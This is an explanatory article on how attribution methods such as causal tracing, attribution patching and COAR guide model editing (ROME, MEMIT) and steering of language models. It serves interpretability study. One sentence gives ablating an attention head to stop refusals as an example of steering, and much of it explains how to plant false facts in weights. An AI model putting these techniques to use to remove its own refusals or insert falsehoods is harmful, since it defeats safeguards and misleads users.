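# Using attribution to guide model editing and steering

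## What attribution, model editing and steering are

Attribution, model editing and steering are three practices in research on neural networks, mostly large language models. An attribution method produces scores that estimate how much individual parts of the model, training examples or pieces of the input contributed to a particular output. Model editing changes a trained model's weights (the numbers set during training) to alter one behaviour or one fact without retraining the model from scratch. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers often use attribution to score the parts of a model, then edit or steer the parts with high scores.

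Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Portland", and someone wants to correct the answer to "Seattle". They might first look for the layers that the answer depends on. Causal tracing, a popular way to do this, adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until the usual answer disappears, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which restorations bring the answer back. To edit the model, they would then change the weights of a layer in that region, and the model would answer "Seattle" in every conversation from then on. To steer it instead, they would leave the weights alone and add a vector to the activations in those layers whenever the question came up, and the model would answer "Portland" again once they stopped adding it.

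Most editing experiments replace a true fact with a false one instead of correcting an error. CounterFact, a standard collection of test facts, supplies both the true fact and the false replacement. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a Space Needle example in which the model initially gives the correct answer, "Seattle", a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject lowers this to 0.001. The paper mainly studies ROME, a 2022 editing method that rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one layer. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

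In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used all three practices in a different order, editing first, then attributing, then steering. They changed facts in GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B, two older open models, using three weight-editing methods (including ROME) and one method that only puts the new fact in the prompt. Then they compared how much each layer contributed to the new answer before and after the edit. Most of the increase was in attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network, although ROME had changed an earlier, non-attention block. So they built a steering method, MEGA, that acts on this middle-to-late region.

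On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT2-XL, MEGA produced the new fact 99% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt was a paraphrase. ROME's rates were 100% and 80%. On a second test, which includes questions about what follows from the new fact, MEGA's average score was higher than ROME's in GPT2-XL (0.50 against 0.40) but lower in LLaMA2-7B (0.42 against 0.50). Within the same model, the best range of layers was 15–40 on the first test and 31–47 on the second. Attribution seems to have narrowed the search for layers, but some searching was still needed.

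### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

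A layer has two blocks, and leaving out some rescaling steps, its arithmetic is short:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The position at the end of the prompt can receive information about the Space Needle only through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward network or FFN, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it and another that determines what it adds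 to the stream when active. ROME edits the second matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from those.

Because every block only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every head and every MLP block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies this additive structure as what lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from components. A component is any part that they can score or change on its own: a layer, a head, an MLP block or a neuron. For example, they can estimate how much each term of the sum raised the logit for "Seattle". The contributions are not fully separate,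 since later blocks compute their terms from the earlier ones, and removing an early term changes the later ones too.

### Ways to change a model

A weight edit is a lasting change to selected weights, meant to alter one behaviour or fact. ROME's edit is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors. After an edit, researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, whether it gives that answer to paraphrases, and whether neighbouring facts are unchanged. For example, an edit that moves Paris out of France should not change the model's answer about where Marseille is. Retention is the general term for how well an edit preserves everything it was not meant to change.

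A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations, or removes from them, while the model runs. In the additive case the change is

x ← x + αv

where v is the vector and α the dose. A common recipe for v is to run the model on prompts that elicit some behaviour and on prompts that elicit the opposite, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The effect lasts as long as the intervention does. *Steer2Edit*, a 2026 paper on turning steering vectors into weight changes, treats this as a drawback: *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes steering as a form of control tied to the process of generating text, where an edit sits in the parameters. Whether that is a drawback depends on what one wants. A steerer can undo a bad intervention by switching it off.

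The line between the two is thinner than it looks, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a good place to see why. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it. In the rank-one case the addition is baᵀ, with a and b the two trained vectors. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write out what this does to an incoming activation o:

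(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + ⟨a, o⟩b

The first term is the old output. The second is the vector b, multiplied by a number that depends on how well o lines up with a. So a rank-one change to the weights has the same effect as adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

Researchers can also use components that the network's designers did not build. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward to score or switch off. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on the activations of a frozen model. The SAE learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has entries. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. It also penalises the total amount of activity across the dictionary,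 which keeps most directions at zero at any one time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as food. Researchers can score a feature, turn it off, or add it as a steering vector. However, the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and small errors can accumulate through the later layers.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average. The same ablation can be attribution or steering depending on its purpose, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues notes. Ablating a head to see whether refusals stop is attribution, while ablating it in order to stop refusals is steering.

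### Components, training examples and inputs

Components are one of three things to which one can attribute a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives all three a common notation, in which f is the model and f(x) is its output on an input x.

Feature attribution gives a score φᵢ(x) to each piece xᵢ of the input, which for text means each token. These input features are unrelated to SAE features, despite the shared name. Data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example x⁽ʲ⁾. Component attribution gives a score γₖ(x) to each component cₖ inside the model.

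For the model that answers "Portland", φ might be large for the token "Needle", ψ for a web page in the training data that puts the tower in Oregon, and γ for an MLP block in an early layer. All three scores could be correct, but the first suggests rewording the prompt, the second removing the page and retraining, and the third editing the block. Feature and component scores describe a finished model, while a data score describes how the model would have turned out without that page. The three fields developed separately, but their methods overlap. In each, some researchers remove things and observe the output, others fit a simple linear model to the results, and others use gradients.

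Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that editing "can be viewed as a downstream task of attribution methods". Attribution locates the problem, then an editing method changes the part of the model responsible. Component scores would be the main way to locate it. Feature scores would help by exposing spurious correlations that need correcting, and data scores by identifying good examples to base the edit on. They extend the idea to steering, where attribution would help choose the components to steer and the examples used to build the steering vector.

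The proposal comes from a position paper, which offers a programme and an illustration about truthfulness that reinterprets choices in earlier work. The paper includes no experiment comparing edits that follow attribution scores with edits that ignore them. It cites the results of Hase and colleagues as a case where component attribution alone was not enough, and so as a reason to add the other two kinds. A less hopeful reading of those results is that locating a fact and choosing where to edit it are different problems, in which case more attribution may not help.

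Researchers have widely adopted the sequence of locating a behaviour and then intervening on it, without waiting for it to be tested. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues is organised around "Locate, Steer, and Improve" and tags each paper with the methods it uses to locate a behaviour and to intervene. By a rough count, about 180 of the some 230 papers in its table have both tags.

That proportion should be discounted somewhat, because the survey found its papers by searching for terms such as "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Neuron" and "Circuit", so work on locating model components was bound to dominate. It also counts weight edits, and even skipping layers to save computation, as steering. Its categories for locating are broad too, with causal attribution including a well-known method that builds steering vectors by subtracting average activations. The count is decent evidence that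 locating before intervening is routine in interpretability research, but it doesn't show how often people who edit or steer models elsewhere use attribution, or whether it improves their results.

### Two questions for the evidence

Does a high attribution score show where a change will work? And does a change that works show that the score was right?

Finding which parts of a model produced an answer is a different problem from finding where to edit it. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use edits to check attributions and attributions to justify edits. A method might correctly find the layers that normally supply "Portland" but not help in choosing where to install "Seattle", if a later layer can override the output of earlier ones. An edit might also succeed in a part of the model that played no role in the original answer.

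Hase and colleagues compared tracing scores with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and found a correlation near zero at most layers. On average, ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability at its default layer, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Because success varied so little between layers, there was little for a tracing score to predict. They point out that a successful edit at a high-scoring component doesn't, by itself, show whether success grows with the score, whether editing that component was necessary, or whether editing another would have worked better.

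Wang and Veitch examined the second question by studying how truthfully Alpaca-7B answers. They selected the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Simple steering vectors worked much better at those heads than at random ones, but when Wang and Veitch used optimised edits instead, 16 random heads often did just as well. The chosen heads' earlier advantage, which looked like good evidence that they matter for truthfulness, apparently had more to do with the simple vectors than with the heads. This is one behaviour in one fairly old model, and the chosen heads did keep a slight edge on multiple-choice questions. Still, anyone who cites a successful edit as proof of where a behaviour is located now has to say how well the same edit would have worked at other locations.

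## How a behaviour is traced to parts of a model

Researchers calculate most scores for a component by changing its activation while the model runs, letting the change carry through the later layers, and recording how much the output changes. Doing this for every component of a large model usually takes too much compute, so researchers have put much of their effort into estimates that need less. A few popular scores are calculated without this experiment.

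### Swapping activations

Activation patching is the basic form of the experiment. It needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, and a metric, which is a single number that measures the behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", and its metric is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is".

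To score an attention head, one runs the model on "The teachers" and saves the head's activation, then runs it on "The teacher" with the saved activation pasted in. Everything after the head recomputes. The score of a component n is

I(n) = L(first prompt, with n set to its value on the second) − L(first prompt)

where L is the metric. A large positive score here means that the head's activation alone pushes the model towards the plural verb. Each component takes its own forward pass (one run of the model), and researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts. That is affordable for layers but not for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

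Causal tracing goes in the other direction and pastes normal activations into the run that noise has damaged. In the Space Needle case of Hase and colleagues, the noise takes the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. One then repeats the noised run, but overwrites the activation at one token position and one layer with its value from the clean run. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in probability. Hase and colleagues divide it by the probability that the noise removed:

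fraction restored = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Suppose that restoring one activation brings "Seattle" back to 0.40 (an invented value). The fraction is then (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. Restoring the same token one layer later may bring back much the same information, so the fractions needn't sum to one, and 0.43 doesn't mean that 43% of the fact is stored in that activation.

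The output is a grid with one score for each token position and layer. A nine-token prompt in a 28-layer model such as GPT-J takes about 250 restored runs. Hase and colleagues keep the highest score in each layer. They also restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example and five by default, so a peak in the grid indicates a group of neighbouring layers more than a single layer.

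A restored activation passes through the attention and MLP blocks of later layers, so it is hard to tell which kind of block matters. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a variant called severed causal tracing, which keeps the MLP outputs at their noised values while the clean activation is restored. Any recovery that remains must not depend on changes in those outputs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, comparing results with and without severing pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers.

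### Estimating a swap from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with calculus. Write F(a) for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the model recomputed, and δ for the change that patching would make to a. A Taylor expansion gives

F(a + δ) = F(a) + ∇F(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇F is the gradient, which records how fast the metric changes as each entry of a changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the estimate

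F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ ∇F(a)·δ

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes ∇F for every component in one backward pass. Two forward passes give the values of δ, so scoring the whole model on a pair of prompts takes three passes, however many components it has. Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-scoring components one by one to rule out false positives.

Patching only the components at the top of the list will miss any that the gradient estimate wrongly ranked low, and saturation is a common cause of this error. For example, a toy model might output sigmoid(6), about 0.998. (The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.) One component contributes 8 to the input and everything else contributes −2. The sigmoid's slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for removing the component is a drop of 8 × 0.0025, or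 about 0.02. Actually removing it lowers the output to sigmoid(−2), about 0.12, which is a drop of about 0.88. The estimate is far too small because it uses the slope at 6, where the curve is nearly flat.

Attention produces the same problem in real models. A head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of its score. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries with large true effects but low estimated ones. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

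How much saturated attention matters depends on what one patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that when a model's whole state was swapped, rather than single keys and queries, 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights frozen. In that case, most of the effect doesn't run through the attention weights, which are the part of attention that saturates.

Gradient-based estimates can also miss a component whose effects partly cancel. Suppose a component raises the correct answer's logit by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers. Its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10%, the estimate is 0.05, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Paths that cancel in the full model then can't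 cancel in every estimate. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

Integrated gradients, an older method, is a more general remedy. Instead of taking the gradient at the starting activation only, it averages gradients at N points on the way to the new one:

F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ δ · (1/N) Σ ∇F(a + (k/N)δ), for k = 1 to N

With ten points, the method estimates a drop of about 0.91 in the toy example, where the true drop is 0.88. It needs N times as many gradients, and it can't handle two components in the same pass if one feeds into the other, so the compute it needs also grows with depth.

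### Scoring SAE features

The same arithmetic works for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The SAE writes an activation vector as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant vector, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Changing fᵢ moves x along vᵢ, so by the chain rule the estimated effect of setting the feature to a new value fᵢ′ is

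scoreᵢ = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(vᵢ · ∇ₓF)

The feature's new activation comes from the second prompt. If there is only one prompt, researchers set the activation to zero, which estimates the effect of switching the feature off. For example, a feature with activation 3 and a gradient of 0.2 along its direction then gets a score of −0.6. Apart from training the SAE, this method takes as much compute as attribution patching.

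Marks and colleagues applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They scored the leftover term ε separately because it held 1–15% of the variance, and ignoring it would have hidden part of the computation. Fewer than 100 features and leftover terms accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because each leftover term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. The plain gradient scores were accurate except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where they were too low and ten-point integrated gradients were clearly more accurate.

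### How far to trust the gradient

Attribution patching is much more accurate for some kinds of component than for others. *RelP* (2025) compares it with activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model must work out who received something. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two methods was 0.979 for attention outputs and 0.195 for MLP outputs. The weak result for MLP outputs matters for fact editing because ROME and several related methods change MLP weights.

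The paper's own method, relevance patching, raised the MLP figure to 0.992. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the score is still an activation difference times a gradient, but the backward pass follows altered rules while the forward pass stays the same. For example, where an MLP multiplies two signals together, the rules halve the gradient through each.

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Errors were largest on factual recall, at 42–69% across the five models tested on it. They were 15–22% on identifying who received something.

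The correction keeps the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, which can be computed without building the whole matrix H. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on the recipient task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall.

The second-order term can also indicate when attribution patching is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the gradient estimate and flag a component when the ratio exceeds 0.3. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, so it was flagged, and adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. In the sigmoid example, the ratio is about 4, so the component would also be flagged. But the correction only changes the estimated drop from 0.02 to 0.10, which is still inaccurate,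 so one would have to patch the component to measure its effect.

The errors have some structure. In a small GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt also tended to share a sign, and if the gradient estimate for a component was wrong on one prompt, it tended to be wrong in the same way on others. A few exact patches can therefore help correct the estimates for unpatched components. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the top-scoring neurons. For estimates of an average effect over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error. On one other model and task, though, the same kind of correction raised the error by 52%.

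Gradient scores that agree well with real patching in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in two models that control robots. The correlation across layers was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Gradient scores are best used to draw up a shortlist, after a sample has been checked against real patching in the same model and for the same type of component.

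### Scores without an intervention

Direct logit attribution scores each term of the sum that makes up the final vector. To see what favours "Seattle" over "Portland", take each component's output o at the last token position and compute

score = (u_Seattle − u_Portland) · o / s

Here u_Seattle and u_Portland are the rows of the final matrix that produce the two logits, and s is the rescaling that the model applies just before that matrix. One forward pass gives the scores for every component, and the scores sum to the difference between the two logits, up to a constant. For example, if the "Seattle" logit is 4 higher than the "Portland" logit, the scores might be 2.5 for one late attention head, 1 for an MLP block and 0.5 for all other components combined.

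The score leaves out any effect a component has through later components. An early MLP block that retrieves the city for a later head to copy might score near zero, while a late head could score high even if the next layer cancels its contribution. Kramár and colleagues found such mismatches in three MLP neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, and the third had no direct effect.

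A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. It needs texts with labels, such as true and false statements, and one forward pass for each text. The probe then fits a vector w and a constant b so that

P(label | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector at some layer or head. Its accuracy on new texts is the score, and w is a direction that separates the two groups. Wang and Veitch's 16 truthfulness heads were a selection of this kind.

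High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read the information, but the model may not use it, or may use it in a way that w doesn't capture. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and probes on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, yet steering the feature that best matched a concept often shifted several other concepts.

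Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single SAE features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and compared the results with two predictions. Where there was any change, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe's coefficient.

The probe does worse than a coin flip at predicting the direction of a change, probably in part because it reads only the last token position. If a feature is active only at earlier positions, the probe predicts no change, so it can't match the direction of a real change.

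Ordinary prompts only move the activations in some directions. Two models could therefore agree on every prompt in a dataset and still respond in opposite ways when their activations are pushed in a direction the prompts never covered. No statistic computed from those prompts alone could distinguish the two models. Gradients can, because they come from the model's computation and cover every direction, although only for small steps. In one case from the paper, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

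### Fitting scores to random ablations

Patching usually tests one component at a time, but an edit may change many, and the individual scores don't always add up to the combined effect. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a minimal example, a chain in which component u feeds v and v feeds the output. Patching u, v or both produces the same full effect, so adding the two individual scores gives twice the actual effect.

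COAR, short for component attribution via regression, estimates scores from group ablations instead. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, compute it for one input z at a time:

1. Choose a random 5% or so of the model's components, set their weights to zero, and record the output on z.
2. Repeat this m times, with a new random set each time.
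3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were present.

The regression finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σⱼ (b + 1ⱼ·w − yⱼ)²

where yⱼ is the output in trial j, and 1ⱼ is a list with a 1 for each component still in place and a 0 for each ablated one. The weight wᵢ is the score of component i. For classifiers the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, so a negative score marks a component whose removal should help.

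Tracing a behaviour this way takes many forward passes. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 for each input to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 components, and 200,000 for GPT-2, which they divided into 64,512 weight vectors.

To test the scores, they ablated new random sets of components, predicted each output by adding up the scores of the remaining components, and correlated the predictions with the actual outputs. On ResNet-50, with 5% of components ablated, the average correlation was 0.65. The best alternative, ablating each component alone and adding up the effects, reached 0.34. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the outputs that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for, about 42% and 12%. Estimating the single-component effects with gradients, a method closely related to attribution patching, did no better than measuring them by ablation.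 COAR still did better than the alternatives on ResNet-50 with a fifth of the data. That took about 20,000 passes, slightly fewer than ablating every component once.

For GPT-2 on short children's stories, the correlation was 0.83 when 5% of components were missing and 0.89 when 1% were. For Phi-2, a larger language model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.66. A plain sum does surprisingly well, given how much the components in these networks interact.

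The test favours COAR, however, because both the fitting and the evaluation ablate random sets of similar size, with over a thousand ResNet-50 components removed at once. The correlation drops when the sizes differ, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 on a smaller image classifier as the ablated share rose from the 10% used in fitting to 15%. An editor would usually ablate a few components chosen for their extreme scores, which Shah and colleagues test separately with an editing procedure, COAR-EDIT. Setting weights to zero also pushes later activations into ranges that they seldom reach in normal use, so a COAR score predicts the effect of this particular ablation and may not predict the effect of a gentler change.

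### Which score an editor or a steerer needs

These methods measure four different things. A probe measures what information one can read out of an activation. Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on the output. Activation patching, causal tracing and COAR measure total effects, which include everything that happens through later layers, and the gradient methods estimate total effects. (In papers on causal tracing, "total effect" instead means the whole drop caused by the noise, 0.922 in the Space Needle case, and the part that one activation restores is its "indirect effect".)

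The fourth is the effect on an intermediate step. To measure it, one uses the same patching method but takes a later activation as the metric instead of the final output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) does this to find the components that make a particular SAE feature more active later in the model. *SCALAR* (2025) uses integrated gradients to score the connections between the features of two SAEs, one earlier in the model and one later. Scores like these help explain how a behaviour arises, or check that an intervention works by the expected route, but they don't show whether the final answer will change.

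Someone steering a model mainly needs to know the total effect of the vector they plan to add. For a vector v at strength α, the gradient estimate of this effect is α(v · ∇ₓF), which takes almost no compute once the gradient is available. The estimate is only reliable at small strengths, so they still have to run the model at the strength they plan to use. A probe can suggest a direction to try, but by itself it gives no good reason to expect that adding that direction will change the output.

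If an editor plans to ablate components, patching with the same ablation or computing a COAR score measures nearly what they need to know. An editor who wants to rewrite a fact needs to know the total effect of new weights on a new answer, which causal tracing doesn't measure.

Even when a location's total effect is measured correctly, training may not be able to produce the desired activations there. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M on maths problems, then used patching, which copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, to find which components carried the improvement. Sixteen of the 408 components recovered 69% of it. But when Asiaee trained LoRA updates of equal size on different sets of layers, the layers picked by patching did slightly worse on maths than random ones, with an average loss of 1.31 against 1.28 (lower is better). Spreading the update over all layers gave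 1.23. On two other subjects, the layers picked by patching did better, but by margins too small to mean much. Asiaee picked the layers by their attention heads alone, although MLP blocks had scored highest, so a better use of the same scores might have improved the results.

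## Rewriting facts at the layers that causal tracing picks out

ROME (rank-one model editing) is the best-known method for turning an attribution score into a weight edit. Causal tracing determines where it acts, which is in an MLP block at a chosen layer, on the last token of the subject's name. The remaining steps are optimisation and linear algebra, which can also be applied at locations that were never traced. This makes it easy to test whether attribution helps by using the same method at different locations in the network.

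### From a thousand traces to one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* starts from 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, gets right. The model gives the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, and adding noise to the subject lowers this to about 8.5%.

The paper's averaged traces have two peaks. One is in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single activation at that token, at layer 15, recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise removed. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP outputs there recovers up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovers only 1.6.

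"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP blocks respond to the subject by adding its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. If so, an editing method doesn't need to find a separate layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits every fact at layer 18, near the centre of the averaged MLP effect.

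In some individual traces, unlike in the average, the decisive token came before the last subject token. For a prompt about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" was decisive and the last token, "Electric", mattered little. In "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". ROME uses the last subject token even in these cases.

### The MLP block as a lookup table

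ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the last subject token are the key k, which represents the subject. The output Wk is the value v, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.)

If the table holds n pairs of keys and values, W is the matrix that fits them with the least squared error:

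minimise Σᵢ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

The editing formula relies on an idealised picture of what ordinary training might have produced, since nobody actually trained W on such a list.

To make a model output Paris as the Space Needle's location, an editor needs a key and a new value. To get the key, they run the model on short random passages that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last subject token. They use several passages because the activations vary with the text before the name. Using the name alone lowers ROME's overall score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1.

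For the value, they search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search uses gradient descent, takes at most 20 steps, and leaves the weights alone. It minimises the sum of two terms:

−log P("Paris" | the prompt) + drift in the predictions for "Space Needle is a"

The drift term (a weighted KL divergence, which measures how much a probability distribution has changed) is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower after the edit. It doesn't always work. After ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

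### The rank-one update

What remains is to change W so that the key k* produces the value v*, while the other pairs in the table move as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and the old values as the columns of V, the problem is

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The original W was the least-squares solution without the constraint, so it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, gives

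ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, one multiplies this by k* and sets the result equal to v*:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

ROME's rank-one edit adds the matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C is the uncentred covariance of the stored keys, up to a scale factor that cancels. The stored keys are not known, so the paper estimates C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

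The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit therefore pushes every output along the same line, and only the amount s differs. At the edited key, s is 1.

For example, suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the key is (1, 0), and the new value is (0, 1). The old output for this key is (1, 0), so Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

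| Key | Output before | Output after | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), perpendicular | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

The edit does not affect the perpendicular key. If the overlapping key belonged to another tower in Seattle, that tower would get 60% of the push towards Paris.

The example with the identity matrix doesn't show what the covariance term does. Suppose instead that the sample of stored keys contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The formula then gives s = 0.09 for the overlapping key, so its output changes little. But for (0, 1) it gives s = −0.64, which moves that key's output from (0, 1) to (0.64, 0.36). The covariance term reduces the edit's effect on keys that are common in ordinary text, but it can increase the effect on rare ones. Real keys have thousands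 of entries, so keys for different subjects can much more easily be nearly perpendicular.

In the paper's main test, ROME made 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, each to a fresh copy of the model. The new answer became more probable than the true one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts but scored only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

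Knowledge Neurons, another method in the comparison, also uses attribution to choose where to edit. It uses gradients to select the neurons associated with a fact, then rewrites their outgoing weights. The edited model preferred the false answer on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. Choosing where to edit by attribution wasn't enough for Knowledge Neurons, so part of ROME's advantage must come from how it computes the change.

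The paper tested the choice of location by applying ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18. This is good support for the location, but the comparison is only between two averaged curves.

### Thousands of edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage one another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports applying ROME to GPT-J up to 10,000 times in a row. It worked well for about ten edits and was clearly worse by 32. After 10,000, it scored about 50% on edited prompts, paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects, which is what choosing at random between the old answer and the new one would give.

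Their own method, MEMIT, solves for all the edits together. It also drops ROME's requirement that each new key produce its new value exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT includes it in the least-squares error, where it competes with the old facts. The solution is

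Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

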